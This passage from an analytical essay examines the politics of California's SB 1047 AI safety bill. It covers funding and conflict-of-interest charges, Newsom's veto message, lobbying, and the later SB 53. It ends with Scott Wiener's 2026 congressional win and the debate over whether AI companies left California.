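The bill's side also had a conflict of interest. While working on SB 1047, Hendrycks co-founded Gray Swan, a company that might have sold compliance services under the law. After Pirate Wires reported this, he announced that he would divest. Alexander first wrote that Hendrycks had given up about $20 million. He later corrected this, writing that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that the larger figure was equity in xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down. Alexander also noted that Lovely, who pressed the charge against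 Li hardest, is an effective altruist.

Khosla attacked Wiener's competence instead of his motives. At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October 2024, a month after the veto, he called the senator "clueless" about AI's national security dangers and said a state legislator lacked the expertise to deal with global risks. Wiener called this arrogant and said he had worked on the bill with experts such as Hinton, according to Founders' Daily Briefing's *Khosla attacks AI Bill Author*. Khosla praised Wiener's work on housing, and his op-ed had described the bill's safety protocols as "reasonable steps".

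### What money and motive can show

Funding matters most when readers cannot check a claim themselves. Outsiders could not fully check investors' predictions that startups would leave California, or safety advocates' predictions that AI would soon help people build weapons. They had to rely partly on the forecasters' judgment, so it was fair to ask what the forecasters stood to gain. Ten groups' endorsements also deserve less weight, closer to that of one opinion, if a single donor supports all ten because they agree with him.

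Anyone can check claims about a bill by reading its text. Whether the kill switch applied to open-source models depended on which copies the bill treated as under a developer's control, not on who Li's investors were. Andreessen Horowitz had strong financial reasons to look for faults in SB 1047, but it found a real one in the fine-tuning threshold, which the legislature fixed.

A grant is also poor evidence that the recipient's opinion is insincere, since donors look for people who already agree with them. An investment is poor evidence of insincerity too, since many investors put money into AI because they think it will do good.

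It is fair to ask either side to disclose its funders, and the side that fails to do so can change. By 2026 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were funding a political committee that named all its donors, while its main opponents in the AI safety movement raised money through a nonprofit that did not, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

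### David Sacks revives the charge

David Sacks, the White House adviser whom Rabois had joined in criticizing Anthropic, revived both accounts in 2025. In October he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. The investor Reid Hoffman, who had opposed SB 1047, defended Anthropic, as Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

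In November Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). He drew on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, among them Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Sacks argued that this "propaganda money" had worked, citing a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39 percent of Americans.

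The poll does not support that conclusion. China and the United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, any of which could produce such a gap without Moskovitz's money. The $1 billion paid for research as well as advocacy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasize. He added that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Open Philanthropy replied that it supported technological progress and that leaders of both parties shared its concern about the risks.

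Sacks, a venture capitalist, was open to the same kind of attack. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accused him of steering federal policy to benefit an industry in which he had extensive investments. His campaign against the donors also did not calm public fears about AI. Forlini reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) that other Trump officials were denouncing effective altruism by name by September 2026, yet 63 percent of Americans polled by Politico saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

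## Newsom's veto and what followed

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 close to his deadline and explained why in a letter to the State Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected to regulating models by size, to ignoring where companies deploy them, and to acting without enough evidence. He did not mention startups, open-weight models or civil liability, the subjects the investors had written about most.

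### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom argued that the cost and computing power needed to train a model are poor guides to its danger. Smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so a law confined to the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had also attacked the bill's thresholds, but because they feared it would cover too many companies.

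Midha's point about better algorithms supports Newsom's conclusion more than Midha's own, because the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that was cheap to train until the legislature lowered the cost threshold. That gap was a reason to add some smaller models to the law, not to leave the largest ones without rules.

Newsom's reasoning was closest to the investors' on the question of deployment. He wrote that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) had said the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse", and Midha and Ng had argued much the same.

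But while a law against misuse punishes the criminal, a law on deployment puts duties on the hospital, bank or software startup that uses the model. Many of those companies are the small firms that the investors wanted to protect. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, worried about such burdens. Mowshowitz quoted his complaint that one of Newsom's executive orders already made would-be state contractors document every use of generative AI, which Ball thought was "no way to run a civilized economy".

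Mowshowitz also disputed Newsom's description of the bill, writing that SB 1047 did not restrict functions, since a developer that had made a model safe enough to release could let customers use it for anything. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, tested the deployment approach with two examples. If a legal company adapts OpenAI's model for paralegal work, he argued, the state can reasonably hold the legal company responsible. But if al-Qaeda adapts Meta's model for terrorism, California can't expect al-Qaeda to comply with its regulations.

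Newsom wanted a law "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He pointed to the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was writing and to his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. The National Venture Capital Association had also wanted California to wait for federal guidance. But Newsom rejected the association's conclusion that the matter should be left to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He also disagreed with those who saw no problem, which put him at odds with Midha's dismissal of catastrophic risks as science fiction.

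According to his office, Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement does not show how large the risk was. The bill's testing requirements gave supporters a better answer, since the tests would have produced some of the evidence that Newsom wanted.

### The reaction

Critics mostly doubted that Newsom believed his own explanation. Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader bill, and noted that the governor had worried about the bill's "chilling effect" weeks earlier. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thought it made sense to have separate rules for the most expensive models, partly because that kept the field open to startups. Ball was the only person Mowshowitz found who thought Newsom meant at least some of what he wrote.

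Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that the governor's office could have raised these points while there was still time to amend the bill. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* argued that it made no sense to veto the bill out of a desire for a broader law, because such a law had even less chance of passing.

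The bill's opponents celebrated the veto. Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for choosing economic growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Reid Hoffman, Garry Tan and the investor Ron Conway also praised or thanked him. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (Zeff, 2025) reports that residents of a San Francisco house for AI programmers held an "SB 1047 Veto Party". Representative Zoe Lofgren's statement, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), repeated her view that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and come from the federal government.

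### The lobbying of Newsom

*Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024), a Politico report, described a campaign by Meta, OpenAI and wealthy investors, who hired prominent lobbying firms, some with ties to the governor. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). That sum covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047, so it gives little indication of how much they spent on the bill.

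Conway had backed both Newsom and Wiener. According to Alexander, he gave $200,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall vote in 2021. Alexander put him first among those to whom the governor owed favors. Transformer wrote that he had "reportedly" fought hard against SB 1047, "seemingly threatening to ruin Wiener's career", but it named no witness to a threat.

Conway's investments do not explain his position well either, since he held stakes in both OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and Anthropic, which cautiously favored the final version. Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand Conway's motives. Capitol Weekly ranked Conway 80th among the most influential people in California politics and described him as someone Newsom listens to on technology, but it did not claim to know how much he affected AI bills.

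Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress (Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) wrote to Newsom on 15 August. They argued that methods for measuring AI risk were "still in their infancy" and that the bill neglected proven harms such as deepfakes. An opinion piece in The Guardian supporting the bill reported that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz published the letter first. That suggests some coordination between the firm and the signatories or their staff, but it doesn't show who wrote the letter.

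Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on 19 August, this time to the speaker of the Assembly, and Lofgren contacted other lawmakers personally. Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, but the Assembly passed it on 28 August by three to one. White and Korte reported that many people saw Pelosi's opposition as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who hoped to succeed her in Congress and might have to run against her daughter.

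The opponents' success therefore depended on Newsom, who was already inclined to agree with them. White and Korte called the veto one of his least surprising of the year. He had twice vetoed bills requiring human operators in driverless trucks, and the state budget relied heavily on taxes from the technology industry. But he also signed a children's privacy law in 2022 and limits on "addictive feeds" in 2024, both over the objections of technology trade groups.

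Newsom gave the best evidence that lobbying mattered. Days before the veto, he said of SB 1047 that "it depends on who the last person on the call was". The remark suggests that he was open to persuasion, though he did not name a caller. His appeal to empirical evidence resembles Lofgren's, and his point about deployment resembles the trade groups', but both arguments were common by September. Lobbying probably made a veto more likely, but nobody has shown that Newsom would have signed the bill without it.

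None of this evidence shows that Rabois played a role. White and Korte did not mention him, and Alexander singled out Conway, Hoffman and Tan as the investors influential with Newsom. Rabois's name is also missing from *Open Letter*, a petition for a veto that listed 228 signatures, including a few duplicates. Three signatories were from Andreessen Horowitz and its cryptocurrency arm, but none listed Khosla Ventures as their employer. Rabois could still have spoken to the governor or his staff privately.

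### The expert group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar and the Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Tour Chayes would help the state develop safeguards for AI. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "ironic" to give this work to outspoken opponents and doubted that anything meaningful would result. Li replied that if running a startup was a conflict of interest, so was running one of the large companies that had long taken part in such discussions.

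Olle was too pessimistic. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced the group's report on 17 June 2025. The group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Three weeks later, Wiener amended a new bill, SB 53, to make the largest AI companies publish safety protocols and report safety incidents (Zeff, 2025, *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

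| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | 10^26 operations; the fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish it and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remained | No equivalent ban |
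| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Largest civil penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for a narrower group of employees |
| CalCompute | Planning only | Planning only |

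SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's disclosure rules and dropped most of its direct controls on developers. *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI* (DiFeliciantonio, 2025) reports that large companies and venture capital groups persuaded lawmakers late in the process to remove third-party audits and raise the revenue threshold, while Anthropic formally supported the final draft. Some of the opponents who had defeated SB 1047 through Newsom's veto in 2024 got much of what they wanted on SB 53 from the legislature.

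SB 53 also casts doubt on one of Newsom's reasons for the veto, that regulating only large models could create a false sense of security. The new law again used computation as its threshold and reserved its strictest duties for the richest developers, so it did even less about small, dangerous models. If that reason had been decisive in 2024, he should have rejected SB 53 too. His concern about strict standards for large models fits better with his decision to sign SB 53, which mainly requires developers to disclose what they do.

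The investors did not get the national rules they had wanted in 2025. Republicans in Congress instead tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected one attempt 99 to 1, and a second, a ten-year ban attached to the annual defense bill, also failed, as The New Republic reported. Wiener compared the idea to "Night of the Living Dead" because it kept coming back.

### Tan's support for Wiener in 2026

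Garry Tan, who had dismissed SB 1047 as the work of effective altruists, later helped its author, Scott Wiener, run for Pelosi's seat. Tan gave $25,000 to Abundant Future, a pro-Wiener political committee, according to The Intercept's *This California Congressional Hopeful Opposes a Billionaire Tax* (2026). Earlier in 2026, the two men had worked together on a failed state bill to stop large technology companies from favoring their own products over smaller rivals' products.

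That does not mean Tan had changed his mind about AI safety rules. He and Wiener had long agreed on building more housing, and both opposed a proposed tax on California's billionaires. The competition bill would probably have helped the startups Y Combinator invests in. However, the committee's largest individual donor, the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, said he supported candidates who favored regulating AI.

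In preliminary results from the June primary, Wiener won about 41 percent of the vote and Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, won 29 percent (Rodríguez, 2026, *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*). Pelosi endorsed Chan (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). Chan conceded on 4 November, the day after the general election (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*).

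*Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) reports that at least $18 million was spent in support of Wiener and $5 million in support of Chan. Tan's $25,000 was little more than a thousandth of the spending for Wiener, so it can't have made much difference. If Conway did threaten Wiener's career in 2024, the threat came to nothing.

### Did AI companies leave California?

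Investors and startup founders had predicted that SB 1047 would drive companies out of the state, and OpenAI gave a similar warning, as Fortune reported. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote beneath the petition for a veto that his company had already "begun the process of moving our corporate offices out of CA". His comment is evidence that the bill frightened some founders, but it doesn't show that the bill would have burdened them, because Nous would have had no duties as a developer unless it trained a model larger than any yet released.

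SB 53 is a weak test of the prediction that AI companies would leave California, because it gives them much less reason to go than SB 1047 would have. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue faces a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of that revenue. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing could have brought a penalty of $100 million. SB 53 also exempts small developers from its heaviest duties, and the predictions of an exodus were largely about startups. A limited search found no report of an AI company leaving California because of SB 53, but it also found no systematic count of departures.

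Taxes complicate the test further. The proposed billionaire tax would take 5 percent of a resident's wealth once, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin has reportedly left the state to avoid it. If an AI founder moved to Texas in 2026, it would be hard to tell whether AI rules or the tax prompted the move. Counting headquarters would also miss any company that kept its California offices but delayed a model or withheld it from the state, as Lofgren warned in 2024 could happen.

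The lack of reported departures after SB 53 counts only against the broadest version of the investors' claim, that any state safety law would drive AI companies away. It does not show whether SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and penalties tied to the cost of training would have done so. If many companies had left after SB 53, that would have strongly supported the investors, because even a light law would have driven them out.
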